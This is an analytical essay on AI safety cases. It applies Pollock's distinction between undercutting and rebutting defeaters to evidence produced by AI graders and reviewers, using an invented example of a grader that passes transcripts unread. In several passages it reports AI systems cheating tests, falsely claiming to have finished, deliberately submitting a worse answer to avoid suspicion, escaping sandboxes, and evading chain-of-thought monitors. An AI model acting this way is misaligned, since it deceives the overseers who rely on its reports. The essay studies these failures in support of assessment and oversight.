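# Undercutting and Rebutting Defeaters When an AI Source of Safety Evidence Is Discredited

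## Safety cases and the evidence AI systems supply to them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and trace its spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. "Assurance case" is the general term for the same kind of argument about any important property, such as security. AI developers came to the idea late. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, began a research programme on them in 2024.

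Some of the evidence in an AI safety case now comes from other AI systems, which run tests, grade the results and write up research. If one of these systems turns out to have done its work badly, the assessor, who may be an internal reviewer, an outside evaluator or a regulator, has to decide how the discovery affects the claims in the case. The discovery is an undercutting defeater if it only removes the support for a claim, so that the assessor no longer has adequate grounds for believing it, though it may well be true. A rebutting defeater is sound evidence that the claim is false.

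### Claims, argument and evidence

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes the core of an assurance case as a tree. The claim that the developer wants others to accept is at the top, the narrower claims it depends on are below it, and the evidence is at the bottom. The evidence consists of observations, measurements or analyses of the system and its design. The argument connects these layers by explaining why the evidence establishes the claims it supports, and why the lower claims together establish the one above them.

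Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from a tutorial by Holloway. A teenager wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and his father asks for a case that Tim is a safe driver. Four claims support it: Tim has met the legal requirements, he has had no accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. All four could be true and the father could still hesitate, because he might doubt that these are the most important topics or that they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want to know something about how young men drive in general. The argument in a case can therefore fail even when all the evidence is sound.

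Higher in the tree, an assessor can check by logic whether an upper claim must hold if the lower ones do. The steps at the bottom go from an observation to a claim, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence in them as a matter of probability. The observation can be far removed from the top claim, as when a test measures the percentage of objects a vision system identifies correctly and the top claim is about the safety of the car that uses it.

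The source of an item of evidence is the person, team or system that produced, graded or interpreted it. Sources enter the argument through what Bloomfield and Rushby call side-claims. If a case relies on a list of hazards, it should also claim, with evidence, that a competent team drew up the list by accepted practice. A source is discredited once assessors have specific reason to think it unreliable on the kind of work it supplied. The list of hazards then stays in the file unchanged, but the case loses the side-claim that justified relying on it. Assessors depend heavily on such side-claims because they do not redo the developer's work. They try to understand the overall argument and examine a few areas in depth.

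Safety cases for AI rely more heavily on the evidence at the base of the argument than those in older industries do. Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for advanced AI for arguing mostly from tests at the point of release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights are one step among many. They also found a published case in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This dependence on tests may be hard to reduce because, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, systems that use machine learning may lack the kind of structure and design that could supply reasons for believing they are safe. If so, an AI developer whose test results lose their value has less other support for its safety claims than an aircraft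 maker would.

AI developers' documents have begun to take this form. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing ends that its developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims. Four subclaims support Claim 3, which states that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. These subclaims draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour.

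In a February report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) wrote in its original review that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". On its own, that criticism concerns the argument, and a reader could accept it and still believe that the risk was very low. METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the report's internal version, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned that report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

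### How an AI system becomes a source

An AI system can run the tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, an "automated behavioral audit" is part of the primary evidence on the model's alignment. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this sort of automation replaces more than the tester's labour. Automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour involve deciding which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results, and each decision affects what the test can show.

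Grading is the clearest case of people relying on a model for work they could not do by hand. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company looked for misuse by running Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn with a prompt to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful output. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

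People read 92 transcripts in total. For everything Sonnet 5 left unflagged, the finding depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged what it should. A model also graded the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the 1-to-10 grading scale. 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, which means that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice.

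Models also do research. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model behind both products solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means it wrote the proof in a language that a computer program can check step by step. None of this is safety research, but Bowkis and colleagues cite AI agents that already do parts of that work by improving models against measures of alignment, generating test environments and monitoring other models' outputs.

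The remaining way is the least like ordinary evidence, because the AI supplies an opinion. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model answered in 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, its review rated the section candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms, including that a passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said the first two would have deserved more detail had there been time, and published anyway. Anyone who trusts the section more because of the favourable part of the review has adopted Mythos 5's judgement. The review opened with a notice that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

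These examples all come from Anthropic, largely because it publishes so much about its own process. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes automated safety tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind too, used alongside human experts and red-teamers, with much of the work done in-house. "[A] safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", Anthropic itself warned in a post of 13 November on evaluations ("evals"). Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommended that developers check AI graders against human experts.

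### Each generation assessing the next

So far people still assemble these pieces into a conclusion. One leading proposal for making far more capable AI safe would hand over that work as well, a stage at a time. Bowkis and colleagues, who doubt that it will succeed, set it out as a sequence of agents. Agent N, working in many copies and together with human researchers, studies how to align its successor, Agent N+1. The product of that research is an "overall safety assessment", a calibrated estimate of

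P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where an agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. "Overall safety assessment" is a wider term than "safety case", and takes in risk reports and even one person's considered judgement. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2.

In the early stages, humans set the research directions, decide how far each result generalizes beyond its experiment, and put the assessment together. Later, the agents propose new measures and lines of research and increasingly write the assessments, while humans come to act more like a research funder that evaluates its grantees' work. The plan depends on Agent 0 not scheming and on each step in capability being small enough for Agent N to do the research that Agent N+1 requires.

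Each assessment in the sequence has to show that the next agent is not scheming. If that agent will also do safety research, the assessment has to estimate whether people will be able to judge the agent's work well enough to get the following assessment right. Bowkis and colleagues are mostly concerned that an agent could meet the first requirement but not the second, so that its research contains errors that reviewers miss even though nobody sabotaged it.

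No developer has put the whole plan into practice, though parts of it are visible. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, the summary of the company's *System Card* (2026) carries over the "low" rating for catastrophic misalignment risk from the August report, which Mythos 5 had reviewed, instead of arguing the risk afresh. The time between model generations may also be shrinking. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a report in which METR estimates that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If that is right, assessors will have less time to redo an AI system's work by hand before the next model arrives.

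### An invented safety case

In this invented example, a developer wants to deploy Model B, an AI agent that does office tasks on a company's computers, and uses an earlier system, Model A, to help make the safety case. The top claim, T, is that Model B is safe enough to deploy. T depends on all three of the claims below.

| Claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Model B takes prohibited actions in under 0.1% of simulated tasks | Transcripts of 10,000 tasks, with grades that show no violations | The developer's software ran the tasks; Model A graded the transcripts |
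| C2: Access controls block prohibited actions | Results of attempts to get past the controls | Human testers |
| C3: The permission checker, a program that approves or refuses each action, has a stated property | A formal proof | Model A wrote the proof; a proof-checking program accepted it |

C1 appears very well supported. If Model B took prohibited actions in 0.1% of tasks, about ten of 10,000 tasks should contain one, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The calculation is valid only if the tasks are independent of one another and resemble the ones C1 is about, and if the grader detects any violation that occurs.

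Real figures of this type are less favorable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that the company had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary office work and can't be compared directly with C1's 0.1%. But they too are based on counting forbidden acts across staged tasks, and such a count is only as reliable as the method used to detect the acts.

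The developer then learns that Model A passed many of the transcripts without reading them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe a similar failure in simulations, where AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Model A need not have had any such purpose. The definition of scheming that Bowkis and colleagues use leaves room for an agent that occasionally games its tasks but has no hidden objective, so Model A could have met the plan's condition for Agent 0 and still have produced these grades. The developer still has all 10,000 transcripts, but does not yet know how many of them Model A read or whether any of the unread ones contains a violation.

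## Telling an undercutting defeater from a rebutting one

The discovery about Model A removes support for C1 without giving a reason to think that Model B misbehaved. In a 1970 paper, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished this kind of objection from evidence that a conclusion is false. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, credit him with bringing the distinction back into research on automated reasoning, where researchers had dropped an earlier version for simplicity. Writers on assurance cases have since adopted the distinction but changed some of the terms.

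### Pollock's definitions

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, starts from what he calls prima facie reasons, which create a presumption in favour of a conclusion without logically entailing it. That something looks red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. If P is a prima facie reason to believe Q, then:

- R is a rebutting defeater if and only if R is a reason for denying Q.
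- R is an undercutting defeater if and only if R is a reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true.

Suppose someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that it is under red lights and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. She should stop inferring the object's colour from its appearance. But she has no reason to think it is some other colour, because, as Pollock points out in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), "red objects look red in red light too". If a friend who had seen the object in daylight told her it was white, that would be a rebutting defeater.

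Pollock's shorthand for the undercutting case is that P does not guarantee Q. Taken literally, this would be too easy to satisfy, since no test result guarantees that a system is safe, and every item of evidence in a safety case would have an undercutting defeater from the start. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath (2021) acknowledges that guaranteeing is ordinarily much stronger than supporting, but he treats the two words as interchangeable because the defeaters that interest him are reasons to deny even strong support. An assessor should likewise read "guarantee" as "support" in Pollock's definition.

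The other standard example, from Pollock and Joseph Cruz, is closer to an AI grader. In the version in Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, a pollster surveys 1,000 randomly chosen Texas voters. Of these, 87% say they will vote Republican, and she concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will. She then comes to believe that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. Although 87% of them did give that answer, she can no longer learn anything about the election from their answers, including whether her forecast is wrong. If she later came across a sound poll with the same result, she could consistently believe both that the forecast was right and that her own survey had been worthless.

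Model A's grades for the transcripts it skipped are like the coin flips, because what Model B did in those tasks didn't affect the grades.

### Weighing evidence against evidence

Pollock illustrates rebutting defeaters with two friends, Smith and Jones, whom you regard as equally reliable. Smith says that it is raining, and Jones says that it is a fine sunny day. With nothing else to go on, you should believe neither. If Smith were more reliable, his report would count for more, but Pollock argues in his 2001 paper that a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion can still reduce the support for it. In both cases, you have to compare two pieces of evidence about the weather.

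Suppose instead that Jones says only that Smith has been in a windowless room all day. Jones has given no opinion about the weather, so there is nothing to weigh against Smith's report. You only have to decide whether that report is any evidence about the weather. This is why an undercutting defeater need not outweigh the original reason.

Formal systems of argumentation, which build arguments from stated rules and calculate which of them survive, treat the two cases differently for this reason. Prakken and Horty illustrate it with three arguments about Tweety, who looks like a penguin:

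- Argument A: Tweety is a bird, and most birds can fly, so Tweety can fly.
- Argument B: Tweety is a penguin, and an ornithologist says that most penguins cannot fly, so the general figure for birds is no basis for a conclusion about Tweety.
- Argument C: Tweety is a penguin, and most penguins cannot fly, so Tweety cannot fly.

A and C have opposite conclusions, and each defeats the other. B defeats A, but A does not defeat B, because nothing in A bears on whether the general figure is the right one to use. In Pollock's earliest formal system, from 1987, A is defeated and B and C are not.

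Without B, A and C would have been deadlocked. The same thing can happen when an assessor discredits a source. Suppose Model A passed a transcript, a human reviewer says it contains a violation, and the assessor has so far thought them equally reliable. She should have no settled view. If she then learns that Model A never read the transcript, she gains no new evidence of a violation, but she loses her only evidence against one, which leaves the reviewer's finding unopposed.

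Argument B also illustrates a kind of undercutting that assessors of AI graders are likely to meet often. Pollock holds that people reasoning from statistics should use the most specific figures they have. A developer might know that Model A grades 99% of transcripts correctly and rely on that figure for every transcript. If Model A's accuracy is different on very long transcripts, learning that a transcript is very long undercuts the inference from the general figure, even though Model A may have graded that transcript correctly.

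An undercutting defeater still needs good support. In Pollock's later systems, as Prakken and Horty describe them, neither type of defeater succeeds if it is weaker than its target. The pollster's case shows why. If 1,000 people flipped fair coins, about half should have answered "Republican", and 87% is about 23 standard deviations from that. A pollster who had only heard a rumour about the coins would have an excellent reason to doubt it, or at least to ask about the coins. Similarly, an anonymous complaint that Model A skips transcripts would not justify throwing out 10,000 grades, though on Pollock's view it might justify somewhat less confidence in them.

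Sources can also undercut each other. Pollock imagines that Jones says Smith is untrustworthy and Smith says the same of Jones. He concludes that you should accept neither accusation. If a developer's two AI graders each reported the other as unreliable, an assessor would be in this position and would need evidence from another source.

Pollock uses two examples to show that withholding belief does not settle what to do. If two picnic sites seem equally good, it is reasonable to choose one at random. But if the evidence for two diseases is equally good, and treatment for the wrong one would make the patient much worse, a doctor should not choose a treatment at random.

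### "Undermining" and other labels

Assurance specialists adopted Pollock's terms and added to them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, divide defeaters into three types, using the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, which makes this a rebutting defeater. If both his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there was not enough to make him a citizen, though he might have become one later. This is an undercutting defeater. If Harry was born in London, the premise is false, though he could still be British. They call this an "undermining" defeater, a category they take from Prakken.

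Pollock thought two types covered every case. In his terms, the news about London rebuts the premise, and a conclusion is defeated when a premise it depends on is defeated. The disagreement would hardly matter if everyone could tell whether a fault lay in the evidence or in the inference from it. When the problem is a bad source, where the fault lies depends on how the developer has worded the evidence.

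The evidence for C1 could read "Model A's grades show no violations". That sentence is still true after the discovery, which casts doubt on the inference from it to C1 and so is an undercutting defeater in both vocabularies. If the developer had instead written "The transcripts contain no violations", the discovery would be a reason to doubt the evidence statement itself, which Goodenough and colleagues would call undermining. They use that label for a faulty test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test has passed, and Model A served as the oracle here.

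*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) considers the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, based on an expert review and a log of users' errors. It classes the possibility that the review process was deficient as an undercutting defeater, and the possibility that someone recorded the logs inaccurately as an undermining one, though in each case a bad process would have produced the evidence. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) classes an analysis of program code that overlooked some errors as undermining, although it is hard to see how this differs in kind from a review that overlooked ambiguities.

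The meaning of "rebutting" has also shifted. For Pollock, a rebutting defeater is any reason to deny the conclusion, so Jones's report of sunshine qualifies even though Jones may be wrong. Goodenough and colleagues reserve "rebutting" for conditions under which the claim is certain to be false. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) uses "defeater" for a doubt that people can go on to confirm or refute, which includes doubts that turn out to be unfounded.

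Finer categories haven't made classification easier. In *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015) compare a two-type scheme, the three-type scheme, and a five-type scheme that splits undercutting into three varieties. They had a reviewer apply the five-type scheme to an assurance case for an infusion pump with more than 600 elements. The reviewer found 127 defeaters but had trouble classifying them. For example, a scenario in which a claim failed looked at first like counter-evidence and, on closer analysis, like a gap in the inference. The reviewer soon stopped using the list as a checklist because an unguided search found problems more efficiently. The case was a draft, and its developers had seldom explained their inferences, which probably made those defeaters harder to sort.

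An assessor does not need to choose between "undermining" and "undercutting". Under either label, she has to stop counting Model A's grades for the transcripts it did not read, and if the developer still wants to claim C1, somebody reliable has to grade those transcripts. The choice also makes no difference to the method of Goodenough and colleagues, which measures confidence by counting how many of the identified defeaters the developer has eliminated. In their worked example of a small program, the developer has eliminated four of eight defeaters. Three of the eight are undermining, including the faulty test oracle. Reclassifying the oracle as undercutting would leave the score at four out of eight.

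They also say it is irrelevant that some defeaters would imply that the claim is false, because all that matters is whether there is doubt. This is reasonable while a developer is listing things that might be wrong, but not once somebody has confirmed that one of them is. For a system that turns out to fail at low temperatures, they advise fixing the system or narrowing the claim, for example by telling users not to operate it below freezing. Neither remedy suits the discovery about Model A, because Model B has no known fault to fix and there are no known circumstances to exclude. An assessor therefore has to separate rebutting defeaters from all the others, but can ignore the rest of the classification.

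### A test for new discoveries

To do this, she can suppose that the source had never reported and ask whether the discovery would still be a reason to think the claim false. If so, the discovery rebuts the claim; otherwise, it at most undercuts the support that the source's report gives the claim.

McGrath gives an example with a human source. Because of a BuzzFeed report, someone believes that a public official persuaded a witness to commit perjury. She might then learn that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* have independently reported that the official did not. Those reports would count against the accusation even if BuzzFeed had published nothing, so they rebut it. Or she might learn that BuzzFeed's reporters relied entirely on one anonymous person with a personal interest in the matter. This would have no bearing on what the official did if there were no BuzzFeed story,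 so it only undercuts the report.

Here are four discoveries that the developer of Model B might make.

| Discovery | If the source had never reported | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Model A passed many transcripts without reading them | No reason to think C1 false | Undercuts the evidence for C1 |
| A person reads all 10,000 transcripts and finds prohibited actions in 40 | Still a reason to think C1 false | Rebuts C1 |
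| Model B can usually tell simulated tasks from real ones | No reason to think C1 false, and none by itself to think T false | Undercuts the step from C1 to T |
| The developer made Model B by training Model A further | Model A's conduct is some reason to think C1 false | Makes the first discovery a weak rebutting defeater too |

The 40 violations rebut C1 because C1 sets a limit of 0.1%, or ten in 10,000. If Model B's true rate were 0.1% and the tasks were independent, the chance of 40 or more violations would be less than one in a trillion. Three violations would not have rebutted C1, because three in 10,000 is well within the limit. They would still have shown that some of Model A's grades were wrong, and they would have refuted a claim that Model B never breaks the rules. An assessor therefore has to apply the test to the claim as the developer wrote it.

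One discovery can also affect several claims in different ways. The skipped transcripts undercut the evidence for C1, but they rebut the side-claim that Model A was a competent grader. An assessor who records only that the developer found "a rebutting defeater" could start looking for faults in Model B, even though the refuted claim was about Model A.

The discovery that Model B can recognise simulations undercuts the argument for T, because it removes much of the reason to expect the same behaviour in real offices as in simulated tasks. It is easy to mistake for a rebutting defeater because it sounds like bad news about Model B. But it does not rebut C1, which is about simulated tasks, and Model B may well behave perfectly in those. More simulated tasks of the same kind would not repair the argument for T.

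The last row of the table matters because developers often use one of their models to assess another, as Anthropic did when Mythos 5 reviewed its report on Claude models. If Model B was developed from Model A, then Model A's habit of signing off on work it has not done is some evidence about what Model B will do, and would be even if Model A had never graded a transcript. The evidence is weak, since further training may have removed the habit and most of Model B's prohibited actions may have nothing to do with careless checking. Because it is a rebutting defeater, the assessor has to weigh it with whatever else they know about Model B.

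An assessor can apply this test, find that a discovery only undercuts, and still conclude that the claim is probably false. She may know that most agents of this type break rules more often than once in a thousand tasks. Before the discovery, 10,000 clean grades persuaded her that Model B was an exception. Now that the grades are discredited, she has no reason to think so. Her pessimism is based on the record of other agents, which she knew about from the beginning, and Model A's negligence adds no evidence against the claim.

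### Knowing what a belief rests on

The test relies on Sturgeon's contrast between the two types. He writes that rebutting defeaters do their work "in splendid isolation", whereas undercutting ones need a particular kind of help. He thinks Pollock's account fails because it leaves out this help.

Sturgeon's main example is a woman who tastes some milk to check whether it has gone off and decides it is fine. In McGrath's simplified version, she thinks she is going by taste alone but is really going by smell alone. She then receives misleading information that she is hallucinating the smell. This is a reason to deny that the milk would smell as it does only if it were fine, so it meets Pollock's definition of an undercutting defeater. Yet Sturgeon thinks she can reasonably go on believing the milk is fine, since as far as she knows her belief has nothing to do with smell. He concludes that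 information that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a belief exactly when the believer thinks her belief depends on that source.

Sturgeon finds support in an unpublished thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar expects that if a house has an alarm, he will see it and stay out. So before he looks, his estimate of whether he will break in depends on whether there is an alarm. After he has looked and made up his mind about the alarm, it no longer does, because an alarm could influence him only through what he saw. To update in this way, the burglar has to register that his new belief came from looking. Sturgeon thinks that people register the sources of their beliefs all the time without noticing, and that undercutting defeaters work by combining with beliefs about those sources.

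McGrath accepts Sturgeon's verdict on the milk taster but thinks he has generalized too far. The taster moves straight from an experience to a belief, whereas the pollster infers her forecast from her survey results. Once she believes the story about the coins, that inference is bad, whether or not she has any opinion about where her forecast came from. Even if she wrongly thought it came from somewhere else, McGrath says, "you're on the hook, epistemically, for the basis you have". He argues that Sturgeon has described a third type of defeat, which McGrath calls higher-order defeat, where a person has reason to think that her belief has an unreliable basis. He also reports an objection by Albert Casullo, who sees no reason to demand an extra belief for undercutting alone if two equally strong sources can cancel each other out without the believer having any view about their strength.

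McGrath seems to have the stronger argument about inference, and he extends it to testimony in a way that applies to discredited sources. If we believe what people tell us by inferring it from the fact that they said it, then learning that a speaker is insincere or incompetent undermines the inference directly. If testimony works more like experience, the listener has to reason about her own belief and how she formed it before the news can affect it, which McGrath finds implausible.

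Sturgeon and McGrath would both say that the discovery about Model A undercuts an assessor's reason for accepting C1. The safety case records that C1 depends on Model A's grades, so an assessor who has read it has the belief that Sturgeon requires. On McGrath's view, the assessor does not need that belief, because she reaches C1 by inference. Both agree that a rebutting defeater does not require such a belief.

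A safety assessor could be in the same position as the milk taster. She might think that human reviewers had checked the transcripts when they had read only Model A's summaries. If she then heard that Model A is unreliable, she would not see that this affected her evidence, and she would stay as confident as before. Philosophers can argue about whether that is reasonable, but her job is to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and the reviewers' approval is no more reliable than the summaries they read. She will learn that they relied on summaries only if the developer has recorded what they were given to read.

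## Establishing what has been found out about the AI source

The developer of Model B knows that Model A passed transcripts without reading them, but does not know why. The grading software may have cut off long transcripts before Model A received them. Model A may have learned in training that a quick pass verdict scores as well as a careful one. Or it may have passed the transcripts to get Model B deployed. C1 loses the support of the skipped transcripts under all three explanations, but each gives an assessor a different reason to worry about the rest of Model A's work.

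### Five discoveries

When people say that an AI source "can't be trusted", they may have found out any of five things.

| Discovery | What it undercuts | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI produced the evidence and nobody said so | Any inference that relied on a person having done the work | System logs, drafts, or the word of the people named as authors |
| The AI is error-prone on this kind of task | Its unchecked results on tasks of that kind | Its error rate on similar tasks with known answers |
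| It gamed the test | The inference from its score to the ability or behaviour that the test should measure | Transcripts that show the shortcut, or a worse score once someone has closed it off |
| A training fault made its reports less trustworthy | The inference from what it reports to what it did or intended | Training records that show the fault, and tests that show an effect on its reports |
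| It deceived on purpose | Its results wherever the same aim would give it a reason to mislead | Evidence that it knew the truth and reported something else in order to mislead |

Discovering hidden authorship tells an assessor who did the work but not how well it was done. Suppose the safety case credits human testers with a report on attempts to get past Model B's access controls, but Model A wrote it. The attempts may still have been real and the report accurate. But an assessor who accepted C2 because experienced people had tried to break the controls would lose that reason for accepting it.

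Establishing that an AI is error-prone requires counting its mistakes on tasks like the ones in the safety case. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. They say that such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, so it would be a mistake to apply these rates to routine grading.

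A system games a test when it gets a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Developers look for this with automated monitors, which miss some of it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the main component of its training monitor reliably caught about 90% of realistic examples of gaming in a trial. The component was unreliable at spotting models that did only the graded part of a task, which is close to what Model A did. It also missed a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. A transcript that shows a shortcut is therefore good evidence of gaming, but a clean monitor report is weaker evidence against it.

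Deliberate deception is the hardest of these to confirm, because a false report looks the same whatever the motive. In one transcript that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to a test of AI research ability and deliberately submitted one with a lower score to look less suspicious. The score alone would not have revealed this. Assessors often rely on a model's written reasoning to learn its intent, so a training fault that makes this reasoning less reliable also makes deception harder to distinguish from error.

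More than one of these discoveries can be true of the same source. An assessor should record only what the evidence establishes, which for Model A is that it skipped transcripts. If she writes "deceptive" in the file, she will have reason to suspect work that a software fault would have left untouched. (How far suspicion should spread to a source's other work is the subject of the next section.)

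### Whether AI authorship is a defeater

If a report turns out to be the work of an AI, that is no reason to think its conclusion false, so authorship alone cannot be a rebutting defeater. It is harder to say whether it undercuts. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, accept that human research contains undetected errors too, but give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch:

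- Training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that humans miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so tip off the model it is testing.
- Copies of a model, and models with similar training, tend to share blind spots. Ten papers may look like ten independent reasons to think a new model safe when all ten depend on one mistaken assumption.
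- AI systems can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers then have to hurry, and the results may depend on one another in ways that are hard to see.
- Safety arguments for systems much more capable than people may use ideas that people cannot follow.

The last of these is a worry about the future, and Bowkis and colleagues say many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch.

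One can reply that an assessor should judge a piece of work by its content and the checks it has passed, whoever wrote it. Whether this works depends on how good the checks are. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on the answer, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. C3 rests on a formal proof, which is among the crispest kinds of evidence. If the proof-checking program is sound, it doesn't matter that Model A wrote the proof. Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the property the developer cares about, but a human-written proof would need that too.

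Some fuzzy tasks are also easy to check. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one, and a careful reader can usually tell whether Model B deleted a file it was supposed to leave alone. People can therefore check the content of C1, but reading 10,000 transcripts is laborious.

The reply is much less convincing for work such as deciding what simulated tasks imply about real offices. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and that training on human approval teaches an AI to satisfy that judgement. The work then passes the check if a reviewer finds it persuasive, and the AI that wrote it may have been extensively trained to persuade.

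AI authorship can matter here in the same way as Pollock's more specific statistics. Suppose an assessor trusts a review panel because it has caught nearly all the serious errors in reports written by people. If she learns that an AI wrote the latest report, she can no longer rely on that record unless AI errors are about as easy to spot. This undercuts the inference from the panel's approval to the soundness of the report. It is hard to say by how much, because Bowkis and colleagues argue for a difference without measuring it. In one experiment they propose, one team would use an AI to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them.

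AI authorship is not a defeater if a sound check has settled the matter without relying on the author. If an assessor has relied on human reviewers, AI authorship gives her a reason to ask how well they evaluate AI work. If the developer concealed the AI's authorship, she also has a reason to check the developer's other statements about who did what, even if the AI's work was excellent.

### The exposed chains of thought

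A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers search it for signs that the model means to cheat or mislead. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward function has access to the chain of thought, it may give a low score to an attempt in which the model wrote that it was about to cheat. The model could learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

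In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had still not trained on the chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The December statement was about another model and may have been true of it. But a developer's policy is weak evidence of what its training code does, and an assessor who has only the policy should ask whether anyone has checked the code.

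The discovery undercuts the inference from "the model's reasoning contains no sign of bad intent" to "the model has no bad intent". It gives no reason to think that Mythos Preview has bad intentions. It refutes only the secondary claim that reward functions never had access to the model's reasoning.

Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it thought some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible. Its risk assessment relied on the claim that if a model needs to reason about something in many steps, the reasoning will probably show up in the text. Anthropic argued that the assessment did not need the text to be a full account of the model's reasoning, and it already had little confidence that any leading model gives one.

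Several tests bear on that claim. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding useful information in the wording. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without being noticed. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. The training error is unlikely to explain this rise by itself, because Opus 4.6's training had the same error. In another test, neither Mythos Preview nor other recent models could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation.

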